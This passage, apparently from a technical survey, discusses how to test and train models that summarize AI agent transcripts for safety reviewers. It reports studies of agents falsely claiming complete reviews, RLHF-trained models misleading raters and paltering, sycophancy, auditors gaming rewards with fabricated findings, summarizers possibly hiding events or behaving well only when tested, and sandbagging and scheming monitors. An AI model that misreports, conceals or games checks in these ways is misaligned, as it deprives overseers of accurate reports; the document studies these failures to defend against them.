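The summarizer omits adverse events 25 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 38 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be modest or very large. The interval assumes that the 200 results are independent, so the real uncertainty would probably be greater if the tester had planted all the events in the same ten transcripts. Detecting a small gap takes a much larger test. If the omission rates were 40% and 35%, the test would need about 720 events of each kind for the interval to exclude zero.

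A reviewer needs to know about the credential file and has no use for the list of holidays, so a good summarizer should omit the credential file much less often and so have a negative gap. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that the summarizer is doing well, and the tester should publish both omission rates as well as the gap.

Planting events well takes some care. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, hid defects in five sets of files that agents had to review. Before the test, they confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files would report each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. They also recorded whether each agent had opened all the lines needed to see the defect. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had opened all those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

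So the agents had never fully seen most of the defects they didn't report, and a tester who ignored this would mistake carelessness for selective reporting. The same mistake is possible when summaries are made from other summaries, because an earlier summary may have left out the event.

The facts also need to be matched on how often they appear. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. An agent that reads a credential file may mention the file again when it uses the password, but the holidays are unlikely to come up again later in the transcript.

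The tester must also decide what counts as a mention. "Consulted a configuration file" refers to the credential read, but no reader would learn from it that the agent had read a credential. Smyth and colleagues accepted a paraphrase only if a reader would recognize the same underlying problem. That standard seems right here too, because a looser one would reward euphemisms.

### Other ways to look for omissions

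Planted events show how a summarizer tends to behave, but they can't show what it left out of the transcript a reviewer has just received. Several checks that take less effort can find those omissions, though each misses some.

Code can search the log for irreversible actions and print the results beside the summary. This is the most dependable of the checks because the summarizer doesn't write the list and so can't leave anything out of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched for forced overwrites of shared history, resets that discard work, and commands that delete whole folders. On the payments run, their search would catch only the overwritten history. In other runs, it would miss a deletion carried out inside a script and flag the harmless removal of a temporary folder.

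Comparing independent summarizers can reveal events that one mentions and another omits. It can also suggest how many events both have missed, by a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If two summarizers each mention 20 important events and 16 of those are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25. Together they have mentioned 24, so an estimated one is missing. The estimate is right only if the summarizers miss events independently. If both ignore inconspicuous events such as a single file read, they could miss ten events and the estimate would still be 25. Independence is hard to achieve. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of their judge designs with a model from a different company, omissions were still much harder to detect than additions and alterations.

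Asking questions is closer to what a reviewer needs. A model answers a fixed set of questions from the summary alone, such as "Did the agent open any files outside the project?", and then answers them again from the transcript. A difference between the two answers points to something the summary omitted or got wrong. The model needs the option to answer "not stated", because otherwise it may guess "no" and happen to be right. Choosing the questions is harder. In the medical study, a judge with a checklist of about 25 items ranked 65% of the omission pairs correctly, and the coverage score from a list of about 62 facts ranked 82% correctly. But the longer list included so many minor facts that its ordinary pass mark flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. A long list therefore needs weights or a carefully chosen threshold to avoid false alarms, though shortening it would miss important events.

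A tester can also rewrite the same event in a more favourable tone. For example, the agent might open the credential file without comment in one version of the transcript and describe this as a routine configuration check in the other. If the summarizer omits the event more often in the second version, it is probably accepting the agent's charitable account of the action. Because the action is identical in both versions, the tester doesn't have to find a matching neutral event.

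Rewriting an event to change its tone also changes its words, which can affect the result. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had this problem with a related technique in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They changed one fact in a meeting transcript, such as "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", kept the summary the same, and measured how much the summary's probability fell under a language model. The drop should be larger if the summary includes the fact. With several replacements for each fact, this method distinguished summaries that included the fact from ones that omitted it with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But rewording the transcript without changing its meaning also affected the probability. When they subtracted that effect from the version with one replacement per fact, the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.62. A test of tone therefore needs another version of the event, reworded just as heavily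 but no more favourably, to measure the effect of rewording alone.

### What a pattern says about intent

A gap of 25 points shows that a summarizer omits adverse events more often than matching neutral ones, in transcripts like those in the test. It doesn't show why, because several causes would produce the same gap. The people who rated summaries during training may have preferred good news. The summarizer may have followed the agent's own account, which left the event out, or treated anything outside the assigned task as a distraction. It may also have omitted the event to hide it from the reviewer.

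Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as a final report that the agent's own records contradict, so identifying it doesn't require knowing what the agent intended. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose that it had left files unread. Both kinds of report would mislead a user.

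Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, which they didn't test. Neither involves a plan to deceive. Graders in training may have rewarded reports that sounded complete because they couldn't tell whether the agent had done the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always finished them, so nothing in training distinguished doing the work from saying it was done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say their data don't show intent behind reports that drift towards the plan.

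To find out why a summary omitted an event, such as the agent opening a credential file, the tester could ask the summarizer directly whether it happened. A correct answer would show that the summarizer could find the event but left it out when choosing what to include. The tester could also tell the summarizer that a person will compare its summary with the transcript. If it then mentions more adverse events, its omissions may depend on the chance of being caught, which would be much stronger evidence of concealment. But any reminder to be careful might have the same effect, so the tester should also collect summaries written after a reminder that doesn't mention checking.

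A summarizer that leaves out 60% of adverse events is a poor guide to them whatever the cause, so a reviewer doesn't need to wait to find out why. The cause matters more to the developers who have to fix the summarizer. Training it on more examples of adverse events could help if it had learned the wrong priorities, but if it was concealing those events, it might only learn to recognize the tests.

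## Training on human ratings, edits and critiques

If a summarizer leaves out credential files, its developers can change how they train it. Much of a summarizer's training draws on feedback from human raters, who choose between two summaries, correct one, or point out its faults.

### Learning from comparisons

People can usually pick the better of two summaries faster than they can write a good one, so the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from their choices. It has three steps.

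First, the summarizer writes several summaries of the same text, and raters choose the better one in each pair.

Second, developers train a reward model, which reads a text and a summary and returns a single score, to predict the raters' choices. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r_chosen is the score of the summary the rater chose, r_rejected is the score of the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a rater would make this choice. If the chosen summary scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted on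 its own.

Third, the summarizer writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Developers subtract a penalty if the summarizer drifts too far from its starting point:

total reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

The source text is x, the summary is y, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the summarizer in training would write y when given x, and π₀(y|x) is that probability before this training began. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.3. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores become unreliable for summaries unlike those it learned from.

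*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) showed how well training on human ratings could work, using models that are now long out of date. Raters made 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. They judged how well each summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post, which is also the position of a busy reviewer. Raters preferred the summaries of a small model trained on these comparisons to those the posters had written 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Coverage improved most, though part of the overall gain came from longer summaries.

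The same study found two faults in its reward model. As the researchers trained the summarizer too far towards high scores, raters liked its summaries more at first and then less, until high scores went with summaries that people disliked. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A summarizer of agent transcripts trained on such a reward could write three paragraphs on the dependency before mentioning the credential file.

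Recent work has mostly changed where the comparisons come from and what they reward. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) replaces raters with several automatic measures of factual consistency. The method uses these measures to choose between summaries and discards the pairs on which they disagree. This makes training data inexpensive to produce, but measures of consistency don't penalize an accurate summary for leaving out the credential file. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) trains dialogue summarizers by sampling a group of summaries and rewarding each one relative to the rest, with rewards for both factual consistency and human preference.

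*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) deals with the trade-off between completeness and conciseness. A LLaMA model's summaries scored 3.51 for completeness when it prioritized completeness and 2.79 when it prioritized conciseness. Their conciseness scores hardly changed (3.92 and 3.95). If this carried over to agent transcripts, a security engineer could ask for a fuller summary than a developer would want.

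### Learning from edits

A developer learns more from a correction than from a choice, because a correction shows what the summary should have said. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb that writes notes for customer-support staff while they handle a case, and learns from corrections.

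After each new message or phone call, a summarizer reads the conversation and the existing notes and proposes new notes if needed. A smaller model, the relevance classifier, then discards trivial notes. It keeps notes where the customer describes a problem, gives context or takes an action, and notes where the employee asks a follow-up question or offers a solution. This shortened the notes by 26.5% on average, with a slight loss of completeness. Staff can correct the remaining notes, and the summarizer works from the corrected versions for the rest of the case.

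The corrections later become training data. Some reflect only an employee's taste, so a model checks them all and people check a sample. A stronger model rewrites any that fail. Training uses only pairs in which the new note is clearly better than the original, with the new note marked as chosen and the original as rejected. This extra training raised the summarizer's completeness from 0.824 to 0.842 and its overall quality score from 0.879 to 0.885, as judged by a model.

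At the sites that adopted the system, average handling time fell by 3% relative to other sites, and by up to 9% in complex cases involving three or more employees. Airbnb didn't assign staff to the system at random, so other changes at those sites may have contributed. The figures also cover the whole system. The share of time staff spent writing notes fell from 10% to 3%, which could account for most of the saving even if the summarizer had learned nothing from their edits.

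Support staff are well placed to correct notes because they took part in the conversation. An employee who promised a refund will notice if it is missing from the note. A safety reviewer may know nothing about a run beyond what is in the summary, so they can fix a confusing sentence but can't add a missing mention of a credential file they have never heard of. A reviewer may therefore leave a summary unedited because they have nothing to compare it with, whereas a note that an employee leaves unedited was probably fine.

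Time saved is also a poor measure for safety work, since a reviewer will finish sooner if the summary hides the problem. The Airbnb employees most like such a reviewer are those who take over a colleague's case and rely on notes about conversations they missed. Time savings were largest in cases handled by several employees. Customer satisfaction didn't change, which is only indirect evidence that the employees taking over had learned everything they needed.

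### What raters cannot see

The main objection to training summarizers on human ratings is that a rater who reads only the summary can't mark it down for an omission they don't know about. The self-report in the payments example would probably get a high rating because it is short, clear and reassuring. A summary that mentioned the credential file would be longer and more worrying, and the rater couldn't confirm it.

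Comparing two summaries helps a little, because if one mentions the credential file, the rater learns that the other left it out. But if the summarizer never mentions such events, comparing its summaries won't reveal the omission.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the problem mathematically. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees an error knows that something failed, while a user who sees none may assume that all is well, so ratings reward the assistant for hiding errors. The size of the mistake for a run s is:

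overestimation = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

G(s) is the true value of the run, and G_obs(s) is the value the rater would expect after seeing only part of it. Training on ratings raises the average of G_obs even if G falls. Lang and colleagues proved that if the resulting agent is worse than the best possible one, then raters overestimate it more than they would the best agent, or it gives up some real value to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that raters form beliefs and make choices consistently, which real raters often don't.

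In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in a small model that advised simulated shoppers. The model had product information that the shoppers couldn't see, and training rewarded it for their immediate satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
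| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions, and found that training had reduced the accuracy of these beliefs much less than that of its statements. So the model seems to have kept the information but stopped reporting it faithfully. This kind of training also increased what the researchers call paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, as the payments self-report does. Another example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning the risk.

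The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it answered, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data can pass into the reward model and from there into the model's behaviour. Developers who want their project finished may have a similar bias towards summaries in which everything went well.

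### Giving raters the source

An obvious remedy is to have raters read the transcript before they judge the summary. Stiennon and colleagues could do this easily because Reddit posts are short. With longer material, raters may not have time to read the source even when they have access to it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters in that position. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on chatbot users' preferences. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how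 people checked code in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more correct, but people accepted more of the wrong ones. The reading model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented and some picked selectively from the passage. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed every test the raters thought of. Nobody had told the models to mislead people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less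 often.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 15 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute, so nobody could read a whole passage in three minutes. The study doesn't show how raters would have done if they had read everything. The models were also small by today's standards. But people rating agent transcripts will often be just as short of time, and access to the source gives raters little protection when they can't read it all.

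### Rating one section at a time

When raters don't have time to read the whole source, they can each judge a summary of a small part of it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) did this with books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A model summarized the sections of each book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Raters compared summaries of one section or one group at a time. The researchers estimated that each item of data would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect from people who had read the whole book.

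To test the finished summaries, people read 40 whole books and rated the summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Most were much worse than human summaries. Summaries of whole books scored lower than single steps because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next.

The raters judged each summary only against the text the model had received. On the payments run, a rater at the bottom level would see the line about the credential file and could penalize a summary that left it out. A rater at the next level would see only summaries and couldn't tell that anything was missing. The bottom level therefore needs the most careful raters, ideally including people with security expertise.

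Even they would miss a problem that no single section shows, such as the integration test that never ran. Wu and colleagues give the example of a mystery novel, where an early detail proves important only later.

### Showing critiques beside the summary

Another model can read the source and point out faults for the rater to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an early critique model on human-written criticisms. One criticism was that a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the kingdom was in a video game.

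The researchers then asked raters to find faults in summaries of passages up to 3,840 tokens long. Some raters saw up to eight of the model's critiques beside the summary, and they found about 50% more faults than raters without critiques. Most of the critiques were about missing content, which raters are especially likely to overlook. In some of the summaries, a person had planted a flaw to mislead readers. Raters with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. Critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, so a summarizer trained on these ratings would get less credit for work that only looked complete.

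McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critique model for code, CriticGPT, with human comparisons. Contractors first put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then compared critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew about at least one bug that a good critique should mention. A reward model learned from their ratings, and CriticGPT learned to raise its score. For each piece of code, software then generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total:

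total = reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized

A higher λ favours critiques that raise more points. These catch more real bugs, but also include more trivial complaints and more problems that don't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance without retraining the model, but they didn't know which setting would help raters most. On a payments run, a critic that listed every file the agent opened would include the credential file, but the reviewer would probably stop reading before reaching it.

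Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though they typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but people invented far fewer problems. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were more thorough than critiques by contractors working alone and had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

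McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, second raters who saw the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. The code was short, so the study provides little evidence about bugs spread across many files. The researchers did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help would produce a better model.

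A rater who relies on critiques has to know which ones to believe. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that judging critiques may be easier than judging the original work. On mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam, one model answered 46.09% correctly. People were right 53.12% of the time when they critiqued its answers and 56.25% when they assessed critiques. Part of the gain may come from seeing more attempts at the problem.

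The way help appears on the screen also affects people's accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. An AI checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, judging 71.3% correctly compared with the checker's 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing people the checker's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

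Raters relied too much on the checker when they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. A critique for a transcript reviewer should therefore quote the line in which the agent opened the credential file, and perhaps leave the conclusion to the reviewer. But the benefit may not last, because as the raters gained experience, the evidence alone stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

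The summarizer can also receive critiques directly. *ReFeed* (2025) trains a model to revise summaries by reasoning about feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together. This should suit transcripts, because adding a missing event to a summary also makes it longer.

All these methods depend on a critic that detects what is missing, so a critic for transcripts should probably list the important events before it reads the summary, as the better methods did in the tests by Fox and colleagues.

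### Rating after the outcome is known

A developer might approve of the payments self-report on Monday and change their mind on Tuesday, when the service fails. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *RLHS* whether people give better ratings if they wait to see the outcome. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant with simulated shoppers. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the shopper found out whether the product met their needs. They then had 200 people each use one version.

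| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants about equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice. The difference became large once they knew what they had bought. A decision scored −1 if the product failed to meet the shopper's requirement and 0 if they bought nothing, so on average the first assistant's users would have been better off buying nothing.

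Outcomes are harder to obtain for agent transcripts. The skipped test might cause a visible failure within days, but the exposed credentials might not cause harm for months, if at all. Some decisions also keep people from learning the outcome. Shoppers who bought nothing didn't learn any more about the product, and a developer who rejects an agent's work may never find out whether it was sound.

In training, Liang and colleagues had a model predict the outcome instead of waiting for it. They argue that the predictions needn't be perfect, as long as the assistant can't influence them. For a transcript, the predicting model would have to work from the full record, because a prediction based on the summary would repeat its omissions. It would also have to detect the credential file that the summarizer failed to report. Developers can avoid this problem by planting the event themselves, so they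 know from the start what a good summary should mention.

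## Training on cases with known answers and on self-reports

Developers can plant events in transcripts so that training uses a known answer instead of a rater's opinion. If a developer adds a credential read to a transcript, they can reward the summarizer for reporting it, even if every rater would have overlooked it.

Developers can also plant omissions. They can take a transcript in which the agent ran the integration test, then delete the command, its output and every later mention of the test.

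### A reward for reporting planted events

A simple reward adds up the importance weights of the planted events that a summary reports, then subtracts points for errors and length:

reward = total weight of events reported − 2 × false items − words ÷ 100

A false item is a reported problem that the transcript doesn't support. In the payments run, the weights worked out earlier were 10 for the credential file (A), 9 for the skipped test (B), and 4 each for the overwritten history (C) and the missing integration test (D). Three possible summaries would score as follows:

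| Summary | Events reported | False items | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: A and B in 100 words | 19 | 0 | −1 | 18 |
| Padded: A to D and six false items in 400 words | 27 | −12 | −4 | 11 |
| Complete: A to D in 200 words | 27 | 0 | −2 | 25 |

The padded summary reports all four events but scores less than the short one, which misses two, because its false items cost 12 points. Different penalties change the ranking:

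| Penalties | Short | Padded | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per false item, 1 per 100 words | 18 | 11 | 25 |
| None for false items, 1 per 100 words | 18 | 23 | 25 |
| 2 per false item, 10 per 100 words | 9 | −25 | 7 |

Training can reinforce only the summaries the model writes, and early on it may not be able to write the complete one. What it learns then depends on which of the two flawed summaries scores higher. If there is no penalty for false items, the padded summary scores higher than the short one, so the model learns to report anything that looks suspicious. If the penalty for length is much higher, the short summary scores higher than even the complete one, and the model learns to stop after the two biggest events.

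The penalty for false items also determines how sure the model should be before it reports something. If an event has weight w, and the model puts the chance that it really happened at p, reporting it pays on average when:

p × w > (1 − p) × penalty, or p > penalty ÷ (w + penalty)

Ignoring length, a penalty of 2 makes the credential file worth reporting at any probability above 17%, and the overwritten history above 33%. A penalty of 20 raises those thresholds to 67% and 83%. The length penalty is 0.01 per word, so the dependency (E), with a weight of 0.1, is worth at most ten words.

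Planting an event makes it certain that the event happened, but the weights and penalties still depend on someone's opinion of how much it matters. The original transcript may also contain real problems that nobody planted. If the scoring software treated every unplanted item as false, the model would lose two points for finding one of these problems. The software should therefore check each extra item against the transcript before subtracting points.

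### Planted errors in agent runs

The closest existing systems are models trained to find what made a run fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, took successful runs by teams of agents, replaced one action in each with a faulty one, reran the rest, and kept the result if the run now failed. They also used real failures, correcting each step in turn from the start until one correction made the run succeed. Together these methods produced more than 2,000 failed runs with a known cause.

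They then trained a small model with a reward that gave equal weight to naming the right agent and naming the right step. Near misses on the step earned partial credit:

step reward = exp(−distance² ÷ 2)

The exact step earns 1, a step next to it earns 0.61, and one two steps away earns 0.14. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. Partial credit makes training smoother because a model that rarely finds the exact step still earns more as its answers get closer.

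The test was Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people marked the decisive error. On its harder half, the small model identified the exact step of that error in 3.45% of runs before training and 20.68% after, without seeing the correct answer to the agents' task. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 18.97%. The improvement is large, but the trained model still got about four runs in five wrong. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) retested AgenTracer and also found that it had difficulty with the task.

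Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, used a reward more like the one for the payments run. They planted errors in successful runs to make 9,533 failed ones, each labelled with the faulty agents and their types of error. The reward gives full credit for each correct pair of agent and error type, and partial credit when only one of the two is right. It subtracts points for wrong pairs, for repeats, and for any answer more than twice as long as the correct list. They divided the total by the highest possible score so that a run with five planted errors wouldn't count for more than a run with one.

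Both teams kept a planted error only if it made the run fail. This filter makes sense for explaining failures but is wrong for training a summarizer. It would discard an event like reading a credential file, which doesn't break anything, and keep the errors that tests already catch.

### Auditors that gamed their rewards

Even when researchers know the right answer, a model may find an easier way to score well than doing the work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) describe this happening at Anthropic when they trained auditors, models that question another model to find out whether it behaves badly. The auditors started as Haiku 4.5, a small model, and each investigated a target model over many turns. For most of the experiments, the researchers had planted a hidden behaviour in the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives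 before a conversation.

Rosu and Wang first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time. One depended on how concerning the findings were, and was used with ordinary target models that had no planted behaviour. The other was all or nothing, and was used with targets that had one. The auditors gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they hadn't established. Auditors trained on the concerningness score pressured targets into confessing, and some of their investigations failed outright. Those trained on the all-or-nothing reward became aggressive and manipulative.

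Comparing investigations in pairs worked better. A judge model compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, and the auditor's reward depended on the result. This probably helped because an alarming tone has less influence on the judge when the other investigation is calmer and has better evidence.

The auditors also needed training on harmless targets to keep false alarms low. In the best version, targets with no planted behaviour made up half of each training batch. After three passes through the training data, this auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Opus 4.6, a larger model. It scored 99.6 for false-positive calibration, which measures how well an auditor avoids flagging harmless targets. The realism score for its investigations also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6, although the reward didn't target realism separately.

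Part of the gain in audit quality may come from learning what this kind of scoring rewards, since Opus 4.6 hadn't trained on this task. But the improvement carried over to different auditing software and to AuditBench, a harder set of targets whose behaviours come from extra training instead of a prompt.

Rosu and Wang studied how the auditors' methods had changed by having a small model summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, then grouping similar summaries. The best auditor had settled on controlled experiments, in which it varied the wording and the scenario and treated the target's replies as data. The gamed versions had instead pushed for a confession.

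These auditors question a live model rather than read finished transcripts, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the same training would work for a summarizer. A summarizer has fewer ways to cheat, because it can't provoke the behaviour it wants to report, as an auditor can, and software can check each of its claims against the fixed transcript. It can still state conclusions that the transcript doesn't establish. It might also learn to write vague sentences that a lenient judge accepts as mentions of several events. Such sentences would be less likely to pass if the judge knew which events are in the transcript and compared two summaries of it.

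The need for harmless cases applies most directly to training summarizers. A summarizer trained only on transcripts with planted problems will learn to expect a problem in every transcript. On a clean transcript, the reward for the payments run would give a ten-word summary −0.1 if it reported no problems, and would subtract two more points for each problem it invented.

### Whether planted events resemble real ones

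Kong and colleagues tested their models on new planted errors and on the human-labelled failures in Who&When. These are the scores of a 14-billion-parameter model for naming the faulty agent, as F1 percentages:

| Training | New planted errors | Human-labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Imitating the correct labels | 76.5 | 51.1 |
| Reward for planted errors | 49.7 | 54.4 |

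Imitation more than doubled the score on planted errors but hardly raised it on the real failures in Who&When. Training with the reward helped less than imitation on planted errors and slightly more on real failures, but Who&When has only 184 labelled errors, so a difference of a few points could be chance. With longer imitation training, scores on planted errors kept rising, while scores on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to learn the style of the planted data.

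*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that points the same way. Its method, SOAP, learns from real failed runs in which nobody has marked the error. SOAP looks for steps whose internal representation in a language model departs from the usual pattern, and treats earlier steps as more suspect when suspect later steps draw on them. With the same underlying model, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.62% of runs on one half of Who&When and 34.48% on the other, while StepFinder, which trains on artificially corrupted runs, found it in 15.87% and 13.33%. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on real rather than planted errors. SOAP also drew its unlabelled examples from the same benchmarks as the test, and used some labelled runs from them to choose its settings.

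The gap may exist partly because deliberate errors differ from accidental ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) produced bugs with a coding agent by either telling it to break the code or asking it to add a feature and collecting the cases where existing tests stopped working.

| | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |

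The deliberate bugs were concentrated in a few types, while the mix of accidental bugs was closer to that in real projects. Models trained on accidental bugs also fixed real ones at a rate about two percentage points higher, with roughly half as much training data. Accidental bugs were less realistic in one way, because they involved more files than the real bugs in a well-known benchmark, which averaged 1.2. The study trained models to repair code, which is a different skill from deciding what to tell a reviewer.

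The same approach could work for transcripts. A developer could give an agent an ordinary task with a credential file within reach and have code log whether the agent opens it, rather than editing a credential read into a finished run. Any credential read would then be the agent's own action, and the developer would still know which runs contain one. The drawback is that an agent may open the file in only a few runs out of hundreds, so collecting examples could take many runs.

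Evidence suggests that tuning on synthetic data can transfer well. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tuned monitors on synthetic transcripts and tested them in more realistic settings. Prompts that ranked higher on the synthetic data generally did better in the realistic test, with one small reversal within the margin of error. Further refinement on synthetic data also improved the realistic results. These experiments changed the monitor's instructions, which allows less overfitting than training the whole model. This may explain why the results look better than those for *Aegis*.

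### When a model learns to recognize planted events

A summarizer may learn to look for signs that a transcript was edited, such as a command in a slightly different style from those around it, because these signs predict a reward. It would then do very well on planted events but miss a real credential read, which has no such signs. A more capable summarizer might also work out when it is being tested and report misconduct fully only then. Test scores would not reveal either problem.

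Models can sometimes tell when someone has altered a transcript. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' earlier replies and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of insertions that contradicted its usual preferences, depending on the method, and never disowned an unaltered reply. It disowned 88% of insertions that described serious misconduct by an agent, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no examples of the model's own misconduct for comparison. A later version, Claude Opus 4.6, disowned even most of its own successful coding work.

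Some of this recognition came from accidental clues. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to certain messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results substantially. A summarizer can't rely on recognizing its own style because it reads another model's work, but it could see leftover tags just as easily.

Developers can look for such clues by training a separate model to tell altered transcripts from untouched ones. McAleese and colleagues did this with the code in which contractors had planted bugs. Small models had trouble telling which code had been altered, but larger models did steadily better, so future models may detect planted events that today's models miss. The contractors also tried each bug on an existing critique model and aimed for bugs it missed at least once in three attempts. This made the bugs subtler but less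 like ordinary mistakes. On average, they were more severe and harder for people to catch than errors ChatGPT had made by itself.

Developers can remove much of the incentive to look for signs of editing by planting harmless events with the same tool. If the tool inserts a credential read into some transcripts and a public-holiday list into others, signs of editing no longer predict which events earn points. The matched pairs used to test for selective omission would also work here. The final test should still include real incidents, even if there are only a few dozen.

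### Transluce's plan for oversight models

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, published by Transluce in July 2026, Steinhardt proposes avoiding wrong labels by running experiments and recording what happens. The aim is a model that can answer questions about another model, such as whether that model sandbags (deliberately does worse on a task than it could).

The plan turns each question into a short computer program. For sandbagging, the program gives the model under study a set of tasks twice, once labeled as a safety test and once without the label. A judge model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program then records whether the average rating was more than 1.5 points lower with the label, and adds a description of the tasks.

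The oversight model trains by predicting each recorded value from everything before it. The description comes last, so the model has to predict which kinds of task produce a gap. A user could later ask it for situations where the other model sandbags, then run the program to check the answer.

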